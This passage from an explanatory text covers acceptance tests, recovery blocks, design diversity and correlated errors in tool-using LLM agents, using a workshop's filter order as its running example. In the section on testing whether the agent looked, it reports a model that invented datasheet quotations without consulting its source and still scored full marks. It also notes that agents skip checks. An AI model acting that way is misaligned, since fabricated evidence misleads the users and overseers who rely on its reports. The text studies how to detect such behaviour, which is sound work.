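*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that, among trials with the same type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed the fault. This link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for the model, so part of it may only mean that some models are better at both noticing and recovering. Across all fault types, agents recovered in 55.6 per cent of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7 per cent of those in which they didn't. The link doesn't show in these overall rates because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and, by the study's measure, one of the easiest to recover from.

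*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) provides stronger evidence that noticing faults matters. When an agent failed a task, the researchers briefly told it what was wrong with its tools and let it try again. Most retries succeeded, so the agents could usually have solved the task if they had identified the problem. They still did worse than with working tools, which suggests that some faults are hard to work around even when the agent knows about them.

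An error message doesn't guarantee the right response either. Woo and colleagues gave six models a temporary error that called for repeating the same request. Five of them repeated it in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one of those five never did. The researchers then restated such errors in a new user message with a sentence of advice. This raised success on ToolMaze's signaled faults by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

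## Acceptance tests for tool outputs

Agents miss many wrong results that arrive without an error message, so a builder may want a check between the tool and the model. An acceptance test checks a result before anything uses it, and either accepts or rejects it. Programmers used such tests long before language models existed, and also worked out what a program should do after a rejection.

### The recovery block

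Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, proposed a program structure called the recovery block. Its purpose was to cope with mistakes that remain in a program's design, as well as with occasional hardware faults. A recovery block contains an acceptance test and several routines that do the same job in different ways. The preferred routine is the primary, and the others are alternates. For the workshop's price question, the block would run like this:

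1. The program saves its state.
2. It runs the primary, which calls the price tool.
3. It applies the acceptance test to the price. If the price passes, the program discards the saved state and continues.
4. If the price fails, the program restores the saved state, so that the next routine starts as if the primary had never run. It then runs an alternate, such as reading the supplier's web page, and applies the test again.
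5. If no alternate is left, the block signals a failure to the program around it, which may be a recovery block with alternates of its own.

Only one routine runs at a time, so when the primary works, the block adds little overhead beyond the test and the saved state. The overhead of saving state can also be small, because a recovery cache keeps the old values of only the variables that the routine changes. The programmer doesn't have to choose which variables to save.

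When an alternate succeeds, the block has masked the primary's failure. This masking depends on an accurate acceptance test. The alternates never run if the test accepts a wrong price from the primary, and if it rejects a correct one, the block may try every alternate and still report a failure.

An agent's state includes its context window. If the model runs the acceptance test, the rejected price of 11.40 euros stays in the context window unless the framework removes it, and the model may use it in a later step. If the client runs the recovery block, the rejected price never enters the context window, which is a good reason to put simple tests in the client.

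### When the tool has already acted

Restoring a program's variables doesn't undo changes it has made in outside systems, such as a supplier's order book. Suppose the order tool returns a confirmation for 400 filters instead of 40, and the acceptance test rejects it. Restoring the saved state would erase the agent's record of the order but leave the order in place. If the alternate then buys 40 filters from another supplier, the workshop gets 440.

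*Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*, a survey by Randell, Lee and Treleaven, covers backward and forward error recovery. Backward recovery returns to an earlier state, as a recovery block does, while forward recovery corrects the present one. The survey also builds on several other concepts, of which commitment and compensation matter most here. Commitment is the point after which a program gives up the ability to go back. Compensation is an action that makes up for the effects of an earlier one.

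The order tool's basket allows a test before commitment. The agent fills the basket, and the client compares its contents and total with the manager's request before the agent submits the order. Before submission, an alternate can start with an empty basket without having to cancel an order.

Once an action is committed, the agent can only compensate for it, for example by cancelling the order for 400 and placing one for 40. The supplier may charge for this, and the cancellation may fail or its reply may get lost.

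Other programs may also have used the wrong result. If the purchasing agent has sent the bookkeeping agent a false price of 456 euros for the filters, restoring the purchasing agent's state leaves that price in the bookkeeping agent's state. Backward recovery then needs a recovery line, which is a set of consistent saved states, one per program, to which all the programs can return.

Randell and colleagues also distinguish repairing an error from repairing a fault. In a database, repairing the error means correcting the stored information, and repairing the fault means replacing the program that corrupted it. They consider repairing the error necessary in most systems, and repairing the fault desirable but not always essential for the system to continue operating. An agent that corrects the order has repaired the error, but the order tool can make the same mistake again.

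*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* recommends that tools with irreversible effects, such as purchases, account changes and messages to outsiders, get stronger verification, idempotency checks and possibly human confirmation.

### Kinds of test

Acceptance tests differ in what they compare a result with. The table gives an example of each kind for the workshop, each with a wrong but valid output that the test would accept.

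| Kind of test | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The price is a number and the currency is "EUR" | Any wrong number in the right format |
| Range and plausibility | The price is within 10 per cent of the last invoice | An outdated price, which matches the last invoice |
| Accounting identity | Quantity times unit price, plus tax and delivery, equals the total | A wrong price that the tool also used to calculate the total |
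| Reversing the computation | The agent looks up a filter's item number, then asks which item has that number | A catalogue entry that is wrong in both directions |
| Reading back the state | After filling the basket, the client fetches it and counts the filters | A wrong item number that the agent itself entered and now expects to find |
| Relation between two queries | A search limited to German suppliers returns no more results than the same search without the limit | A missing supplier that neither search finds |

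A plausibility test can accept a wrong value and reject the correct one. The workshop last paid 11.40 euros for the filter, and the supplier now charges 13.10, which is 15 per cent more. A client that allows a change of up to 10 per cent accepts the outdated price and rejects the current one.

How a programmer writes a range test affects whether it catches NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for the result of an invalid calculation. Ordering comparisons with NaN are always false, so the rule "reject the price if it is above 12" accepts NaN, while "accept the price if it is at most 12" rejects it. Prata, Rela and colleagues ran into this problem in *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior* and had to add a separate test.

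Checking a tool's output by reversing the computation works best when the reverse step uses different information. If a tool converts 100 francs to euros at an outdated rate and the client converts the result back at the same rate, the client gets 100 francs whatever the rate was, so the check misses the error.

Tests that compare related queries don't need a known answer, but the relation they check has to be strict enough to catch faults. In Li and colleagues' example, a search with a badly written company size returned as many people as a search with no size at all. A test requiring the narrower search to return no more results than the broader one would have passed this faulty reply, because the counts were equal. Requiring fewer results would have caught it, but would also raise a false alarm whenever every record fits the limit.

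The outdated price of 11.40 euros can pass every test in the table. Its format is right, it matches the last invoice, and the sums agree if the tool calculated them from the saved price.

### Coverage and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a test works. Its detection coverage, C, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that it rejects. If a fraction p of N outputs is wrong, then on average:

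- true alarms = N × p × C
- missed wrong outputs = N × p × (1 − C)
- false alarms = N × (1 − p) × F

Suppose 2 per cent of the price tool's outputs are wrong, and the test has a coverage of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A thousand calls then give these results:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
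| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The test lowers the share of wrong prices among those the agent uses from 2 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. But only 12 of the 61 alarms are correct, so anyone who investigates them will find nothing wrong about four times out of five, and may stop checking the alarms.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose each alarm costs 5 euros of the manager's time and each wrong price that gets through costs the workshop 44 euros, the amount by which the filters exceeded the manager's limit. The 61 alarms then cost 305 euros and prevent losses of 528 euros, if the manager always finds the right price. At these rates, the test saves money when a wrong price costs more than about five times as much as an alarm.

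When wrong outputs are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of alarms that are true more than raising the coverage does. With a coverage of 90 per cent, the test would give 18 true alarms and still 49 false ones. With the original coverage and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would give 12 true alarms and about 10 false ones. The share of true alarms also rises when the tool is wrong more often. If 20 per cent of its outputs were wrong, the original test would give 120 true alarms and 40 false ones.

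A builder can also combine two tests and reject any output that either test rejects. If each has a coverage of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, together they have a coverage of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent. In the thousand calls, they would raise 17 true alarms and 96 false ones. Tests that compare a price with the same past invoices won't err independently, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

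A coverage figure depends on the mix of errors used to measure it. The 60 per cent could be an average of 100 per cent for misplaced decimal points and zero for outdated prices. If the tool mostly returns outdated prices, the test will miss most of the tool's errors.

### Programmers who wrote their own checks

Someone has to think of the tests, and a 1990 experiment suggests that people differ greatly in how well they do this. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall asked 24 programmers, each working alone, to write checks for an aerospace program. The programmers first wrote checks using only the requirements specification, then read the code of an existing version of the program and added more checks to it.

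The researchers ran the programs with the checks in place and compared the checks with voting, in which several versions of a program calculate the same result and a disagreement reveals an error. Some checks that could have worked missed errors because the programmer had put them in the wrong place, and many reported errors that didn't exist. Checks written from the specification alone did worse than those checks combined with ones based on the code.

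The checks nevertheless found faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million random inputs. The researchers' explanation is that checks inside a program can examine its intermediate values, while voting compares only final results.

The checks were compared with voting among two and three versions on 100,000 new inputs. Both methods revealed the same number of faults, but not the same faults. If a check detected any of the errors from a fault, it detected all of them, whereas voting caught only some of the failures that a fault caused.

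These results are less encouraging for an agent's builder than for the programmers in the experiment. The builder usually has only the tool's description, which corresponds to the weaker condition, and a test in the client can check only the final reply. The checks' advantage over voting came from inside the program, so only the tool's own programmer can use it, for example by checking the age of a saved price.

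### Fail-bounded behaviour

Even an imperfect test limits which errors get through, and Prata and colleagues built a failure model on this idea. They call a system fail-bounded if it produces a correct output, produces a wrong output whose error stays within a bound set by the tests on the output, or stops producing output. The model lies between two older ones. If the bound shrinks to zero, every output is correct and the system is fail-silent. If the bound grows without limit, the system can return any value, so it is Byzantine in the values it returns.

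The model requires that the test always runs and that nothing changes the result afterwards. To see how often this holds, the researchers flipped single bits at random in a computer that was multiplying two 200-by-200 matrices (tables of numbers). For the test, the program adds a row and a column of sums to the input matrices, multiplies them as usual and checks that the sums in the result still match its entries. Because computers round decimal numbers, the test has to tolerate small differences.

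| Outcome | No test | Ordinary test | Protected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 45.7% | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| No output, after a crash or a detected error | 23.8% | 53.6% | 52.9% |
| Wrong output within the tolerance | 4.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Wrong output outside the tolerance | 25.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Faults injected | 2,809 | 8,645 | 9,768 |

The ordinary test stopped most of the wrong results. It missed the others mainly because the data changed before the program calculated the sums or after it checked them, or because the fault made the program skip the test.

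The protected version keeps an error-detecting code on the data from start to finish. It also runs the test twice, and each successful run contributes part of a "magic number" that the program writes next to the result. Whoever reads the file rejects any result without the right number. This version let through no wrong output outside the tolerance, and the researchers estimate with 99 per cent confidence that at most 0.05 per cent of such faults would produce one. For matrices of this size, a single run of the test took less than 1 per cent of the computing time.

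An agent's tests have the same two weaknesses. A model told to check every price may skip the check, or it may check one number and then type another into the order. A client can prevent both by running the test itself and passing the tested value directly to the order tool.

An acceptance range for prices bounds the error only if the true price is also in the range. If the client accepts only prices between 9 and 14 euros and the true price is in that range, an accepted price is wrong by at most 5 euros, or 200 euros for 40 filters. But if the supplier now charges 20 euros, the client still accepts the outdated price of 11.40, which is 8.60 too low. A limit of 480 euros on what the order tool can spend is safer because it applies to the payment instead of the reported price. Neither limit prevents the agent from ordering the wrong item, such as gaskets instead of filters.

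Bounded errors are easiest to tolerate when a later step corrects them. Prata and colleagues also tested a commercial controller for gas-fired pottery furnaces, which repeatedly measures the temperature and adjusts the flame. If one setting is slightly wrong, the next measurement shows the effect and the controller compensates. After almost 50,000 injected faults, they put the share of undetected errors at no more than 0.009 per cent, with about 14 per cent more running time. An agent that searches for suppliers can similarly recover from one poor result by searching again, but a purchase has no later measurement to correct it.

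The experiments concern random hardware faults, which often produce wildly wrong numbers. But Natella and colleagues found small deviations in faulty software, and a test with a tolerance accepts these.

### The agent's own judgement

An agent that reads a tool's reply and decides whether to believe it is also applying an acceptance test, which has its own coverage and false-alarm rate. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* estimates both. The agents it tested treated 58.8 per cent of wrong values as a problem, and 26.8 per cent of successful calls. If 2 per cent of a thousand outputs are wrong, such an agent raises 12 true alarms and 263 false ones. It catches as many wrong prices as the test in the earlier calculation but raises more than five times as many false alarms.

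These rates come from one set of tasks, and an agent that remarks on a result may still use it. But the calculation shows why an instruction to distrust every reply can backfire, since it may add many false alarms while raising coverage only a little.

A model's judgement is mostly a plausibility test. It can flag 1,140 euros as too much for a filter without a rule about filters, which makes it useful for replies that no programmer foresaw. It can't check the figure against the supplier's current price unless that price is in the context window.

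#### A verifier that caught everything

A framework can also run a separate verifier on each answer. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* reports a test of this on 100 artificial tasks, in which a simulated tool sometimes returned plausible but wrong output in the correct format. The test compared six ways of organising the work, with 1,200 runs each. The five without a verifier, which included simple retries and complete replanning, returned an undetected wrong answer in 13.2 to 17.6 per cent of runs. The system with the verifier returned none, and all its runs succeeded. It averaged 3.12 calls to tools, models and the verifier per run, compared with 1.74 for the same system without the verifier.

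Retries and replanning did no better than a fixed sequence of steps because nothing signalled that a retry was necessary. In recovery-block terms, these methods had alternates but no acceptance test. When a fault came with an error signal, the system succeeded in 99.3 per cent of runs with or without the verifier.

How far the zero applies to real tools depends on what the verifier knows. The system called the verifier 1.14 times per run and recovered in 13.9 per cent of runs, which is consistent with checking every answer once and checking again after each recovery. The verifier therefore seems to have missed nothing and raised hardly any false alarms. Few real tests are that accurate, but a verifier with access to the right answers would be. The simulated tools had known correct behaviour, and each task came with an expected answer and criteria for success. The workshop's agent has no record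 of the correct price of a filter. The paper limits the result to its own fault templates.

A smaller test used a live model with simulated tools. The system succeeded in all 30 runs with the verifier and in 29 of 30 without it.

### Testing whether the agent looked

An agent can also give a right answer without consulting its source. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes such a case at the chip maker Infineon, where agents extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. A setting that forced one model's output into a fixed format also blocked the symbols it uses to start a tool call. So the model filled in the values without opening the datasheet and invented a quotation to support each one. The values were right, so the model scored full marks against the known answers.

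Ye and Lin therefore wrote a detector that ignores the value and reads only the log of tool calls. It applies two rules to an extraction that has passed the comparison:

- It raises a flag if the agent never called a tool to navigate the datasheet.
- It also raises a flag if the agent navigated the datasheet but never used the text search or the table extractor, the tools it would need for a second look.

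Like the magic number, the rules check for evidence that a step took place. To test them, the researchers planted 50 faults by withholding either the navigation tools or the checking tools and supplying a correct value. The detector flagged all 50 faults and none of the 207 ordinary extractions by three models.

Ye and Lin say that the first result is true by construction, because each planted fault removed exactly the calls that the rules look for. It does not estimate coverage for other faults. The second result is weaker evidence about false alarms than the number 207 suggests, because many of the extractions repeat the same question. If all were independent, the false-alarm rate would be below 1.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Counting each combination of model and question only once raises this limit to 4 per cent, and counting each question only once raises it to about 11 per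 cent.

The next experiment tested agents that make all the right calls but get the wrong content. In 100 runs with two models, every tool call appeared to succeed but returned either nothing or text from a different component's datasheet. Eight runs produced answers, all of them wrong. Six were faithful readings of the wrong datasheet, and two came from the model's memory. The detector's rules can't catch these errors because the agent used its tools correctly.

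Another test searches the intended datasheet for the agent's quotation. It did better on the runs with the wrong datasheet, flagging all eleven that contained a quotation. In five of those eleven runs, the agent had already declined to answer.

In the company's own trial of the service, the log covered 17 of 126 jobs. Only 14 of those could have raised a flag, and none did. A person discovered that the model had never opened the datasheet by reading its log.

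Ye and Lin also tried to check the datasheets' claims by measuring the components. Their apparatus could settle only 2 of 37 claims. Both were simple range tests, such as whether the measured air pressure lies within a sensor's stated operating range. For the others, the apparatus lacked a reference standard, couldn't reproduce the stated conditions or wasn't precise enough.

Their measurement test can also return "inconclusive". It does so when the difference between the measured and the stated value is smaller than

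√(u² + t²),

where u is the uncertainty of the measurement and t the tolerance in the datasheet. A test with only two verdicts would have to count such a case as a pass or a failure. The workshop's client could use the third verdict when the supplier's page won't load and it has nothing to compare the price with. It could then leave the basket open and ask the manager.

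## Design diversity and correlated failures

A client that has only the price tool's answer can judge whether 11.40 euros is plausible, but it needs a second source to compare the answer with. If different people built the two sources, the sources may not make the same mistake on the same request. Engineers call this use of separately built sources "design diversity".

The idea of design diversity is older than electronic computers. An 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", then people, and having them use different methods.

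### N-version programming

The best-known form of design diversity is N-version programming, which Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces to work he began at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1975. It works like this:

1. A coordinating team writes a specification that states what the program must do and leaves open how.
2. N teams each write a version of the program. They may not talk to each other, and they send their questions to the coordinators in writing. The coordinators can also require each team to use a different programming language or algorithm.
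3. All the versions run on the same input. At agreed points, a supervising program collects their results and looks for a value that enough of them share.
4. The system uses this value. The supervising program can also use the agreed values to repair the state of a version that went wrong.

The comparison in step 3 requires no knowledge of filters or prices, whereas somebody has to write an acceptance test for each service. This makes the comparison attractive for an agent that calls many tools it knows little about.

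As with Cristian's storage units, a majority vote needs at least three versions. With two, a system can only detect a disagreement, but that is enough if it can stop safely. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

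### Answers that can be compared

Two correct programs can return slightly different results because of rounding. Avizienis's supervising program therefore accepts numbers that differ within a stated range, and it ignores cosmetic differences in text, such as extra spaces. A client that compares prices must also first convert them to the same currency, quantity and tax basis, or it will report a disagreement between two correct sources.

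When a client compares answers using a tolerance, two answers can both match a third without matching each other. Suppose the client treats prices within 5 cents of each other as equal, and three sources return 13.06, 13.10 and 13.14 euros. The second price matches the other two, but the first and third don't match. The client needs a rule for these cases, such as taking the middle value.

The client should also compare the prices before applying the manager's limit. If two sources convert the filter's Swiss price to 11.998 and 12.002 euros, the difference is trivial. But if each source first checks whether the filter costs under 12 euros, one returns yes and the other returns no.

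Free-text answers are the hardest to compare, since two models can recommend the same filter in different words. Asking for a part number solves this. Yes-or-no answers would be even easier to compare, but two wrong ones always match, so the client would never notice when both sources are wrong. Errors in a price are easier to catch because two unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same number.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

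How much voting helps depends on how often versions fail on the same input. Two versions' failures are statistically independent if knowing that one failed doesn't change the probability that the other did. If the failures are independent and each version fails once in a thousand requests, both fail on the same request once in a million requests.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working alone, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The specification came from an earlier experiment, which had exposed its ambiguities. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing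 wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs.

However, at least two versions failed together in 1,255 of the million tests. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 tests. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

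The student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had trouble with the same parts of the problem, and about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The students hadn't copied from each other, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined involved versions from both universities.

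Voting still helped. A later summary of the data gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three, about 17 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for a group of three would have been roughly 0.000001.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis objected that the students had not followed N-version programming as UCLA had developed it. He found no documented rules for keeping the programmers apart and no controlled way of answering their questions. He concluded that the results measured a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers".

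In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had isolated the programmers and handled questions by email, as their original paper stated. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, but accepted that one of these comparisons may be unfair because the test inputs weren't random.

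Their more important reply was to the claim that UCLA had obtained different results. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in six versions of an aircraft landing program and found few. But programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and a vote compares outputs, so the number of identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which limited how much the teams' programs could differ.

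The best evidence in the dispute is a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, in which one of the critics took part. Its results were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently. Voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate about 30-fold, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. The dispute is mainly about how much a more disciplined process could reduce common failures. Knight and Leveson claimed that calculations that assume independent failures overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless, and they limited even this conclusion to the program they had tested.

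### Why separate development doesn't give independence

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) use a mathematical model to explain why programs can fail together even when the people who wrote them never communicated. The model covers all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x is θ(x), the share of these programs that fail on it. E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often users send each one.

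- A randomly chosen version fails on input x with probability θ(x), so its overall probability of failure is E θ.
- If two teams work separately, both of their versions fail on a given input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
- Over all inputs, the two versions therefore fail together with probability E(θ²).

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, is defined as Var θ = E(θ²) − (E θ)². Rearranging this gives the result:

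P(both fail) = (E θ)² + Var θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. So whenever some of these inputs are harder than others, separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and nobody makes a mistake on the rest:

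| | Easy inputs (99%) | Hard inputs (1%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Two versions fail together | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Two versions fail together, if failures were independent | | | 0.005² = 0.000025 |

The true rate of joint failure is a hundred times the predicted one, because the first version fails only on hard inputs, and on those the second fails with probability 0.5 instead of 0.005.

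A low failure rate doesn't protect against this. If θ were 0.005 for every input, each version would fail as often as in the table, but two versions would fail together at a rate of only 0.000025. The difference comes entirely from how unevenly the failures are spread across inputs.

### When extra versions are useless or harmful

In the same example, three versions with a majority vote are no better than one. On a hard input, at least two of the three fail with probability

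3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5,

which is also the probability that a single version fails. The system therefore still fails on 0.5 per cent of all inputs, and the same is true with five versions or fifty-one. Independence would predict a rate of about 0.0075 per cent for three versions.

If most programmers get an input wrong, voting raises the failure rate on that input. With θ = 0.6 on the hard inputs, a single version fails on 60 per cent of them and a majority of three fails on about 65 per cent. Adding more versions pushes the rate towards 100 per cent. Voting helps on inputs that fewer than half of the programmers get wrong. With θ = 0.1, a majority of three lowers the failure rate on the hard inputs from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

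Eckhardt and Lee also work through a milder case that they consider realistic. No input causes more than 10 per cent of programmers' versions to fail, and a single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Reducing the failure rate below one in a billion would take 5 versions if failures were independent, but takes 17 under their model. They had to assume how difficulty is distributed, because nobody had measured it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that testing and repair make each version more reliable, but may also make the versions more alike in the inputs on which they still fail.

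The price tool has hard inputs too. An item number that the supplier has reassigned, or a price for a pack of ten, can mislead two programmers who work independently. If the workshop's filters come in packs of ten and two tools report the pack price as the unit price, their results match but are ten times too high.

### Using different methods

The model assumes that all teams draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, generalised it to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the result in this form:

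P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the two failure rates. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In theory, then, two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

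To see the range, suppose each method fails half the time on its own hard 1 per cent of inputs and never on the others. Only the overlap between the two sets of hard inputs varies:

| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Covariance | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the same inputs) | 0.002475 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5% | 0.001225 | 0.00125 |
| 0.01% (as expected by chance) | 0 | 0.000025 |
| None | −0.000025 | 0 |

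An agent's builder should therefore choose a second source that is reliable when the first is not. The price tool is most likely to be wrong just after a price change, and so is the workshop's last invoice, so their failures have a large positive covariance. The supplier's live web page shows the correct price at those times, but an agent may misread it if it lists several discounts. The web page is still a better second source than the invoice, even if the agent misreads it more often than the invoice is out of date.

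Asking the same source a different question takes less work. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) call this data diversity in *Modelling Software Design Diversity* and report a test of it on the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. When a program failed, researchers ran it again on a slightly altered input. The second run failed between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault. The workshop's agent could look up the filter by name instead of by item number, which may avoid a mistake in the number but will return the same saved price.

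### Sources that share an origin

The teams in these models work separately, but many of an agent's sources repeat data from another source. Two price services may both read a file that the supplier exports every Sunday night. If the supplier raises the price on Monday, both services return the old price of 11.40 euros until the next export. This is a common-mode failure, in which several components fail in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal the error. If the agent adds the supplier's live page and takes a majority vote, it chooses the old price, because two of the three sources return it.

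Web pages copy each other in the same way. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2012), Xian Li, Dong and colleagues compared stock data from 55 websites and flight data from 38. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be fairly clean, but the sites gave more than one value for about 70 per cent of the items. A simple vote, which takes the most common value, was correct about 91 per cent of the time for stocks and 86 per cent for flights. Some of the flight sites that copied from each other were inaccurate, and a method that gave less weight to likely copies did better on flights than the simple vote.

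An agent should therefore count origins instead of pages. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of a shared origin than agreement on correct values, because accurate sources agree anyway. If two services misspell a product's name in the same way, or both list a filter that the supplier discontinued years ago, they probably use the same data. A builder can look for such cases before relying on the pair or, more simply, ask the operators where their prices come from.

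### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with N-version programming again. Developers of agents also use several models to answer the same question or check each other's answers. The benefit of both methods depends on the models making different mistakes, but they may make the same ones because their developers train them on much of the same text.

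*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, testing more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Comparing two models' answers on that leaderboard would therefore have revealed only 40 per cent of the cases in which both were wrong.

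Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. Another paper from 2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. The exact figures may have changed, since these results cover models from 2025 and earlier, but the results give no reason to expect better models to make more independent mistakes.

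Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests one explanation. Better language models no longer make careless mistakes on easy questions, which were the mistakes that differed from model to model. They still fail on questions that are hard for every model, or where their shared training text contains a popular falsehood. For the workshop, a second model is a reasonable check on whether the first has misread a web page, but a poor check on the filter's current price if neither looks it up, because both may have learned the price from the same old catalogue.

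### A complex channel and a simple one

The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula is hard to measure, because a builder would have to know how difficult each input is for each method. Littlewood and Rushby avoided this problem for one kind of two-channel system, in which either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults, in which case it will never fail.

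The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain is an example of design diversity. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and did much less. If either system detected danger, it shut down the reactor.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that would make it fail some day. The argument has four steps:

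1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, so it can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole and doesn't depend on the current demand. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail this time.
4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

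If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect (p_B), the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two numbers is valid because a perfect B would never fail, even on the demands that A finds difficult. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary versions isn't valid, because they tend to fail on the same difficult demands.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and this uncertainty can bring dependence back. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers were equally likely to have been careful, with p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, or less careful, with p_A = 0.003 and p_B = 0.03. Multiplying the averages, 0.002 and 0.02, gives 0.00004, but the average of the two products is 0.00005 because A and B are likely to be worse at the same time. Littlewood and Rushby show how to obtain a cautious bound that allows for this dependence.

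### A simple checker for an agent

The workshop could apply the argument to overspending. The agent is the complex channel, and a few lines of code in the order tool are the simple one. The code reads the basket's total and blocks any order above 480 euros. If the agent tries to overspend on 2 per cent of purchases and the code has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, at most 0.02 per cent of purchases exceed the limit.

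This requires a check that could be perfect. The code must use the amount the supplier will charge, including tax and delivery, not a total calculated from the price tool's outdated price. The agent must also have no other way to place an order.

Most acceptance tests have gaps in their specifications, so they can accept wrong results even when they are implemented correctly. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, call these tests partial checkers. In their example, a program calculates the sine of a number x between 0 and 2, and the checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or clearly above x. For x = 1.2, the correct result is about 0.93, but the checker would also accept 0.5.

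Popov and Strigini warn that engineers question whether multiple versions fail independently but readily trust checkers, although the same dependence can affect both. A request that causes the main program to fail may also be one the checker handles poorly. A checker's coverage also depends on the mix of errors the program makes, so coverage measured with one program may not hold for another. For example, the sine checker will catch many errors from a program whose results are too high but none from one whose results are too low.

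A language model that reviews another model's work is not a simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. It may catch many errors, but nobody can plausibly claim that it will never fail, so its failures may coincide with those of the model it reviews. A spending limit, a list of approved suppliers or a rule that the agent can't delete records is a much better candidate. But such rules can block legitimate purchases, for example if the manager has agreed to pay more this month.

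### When a second source is worth its cost

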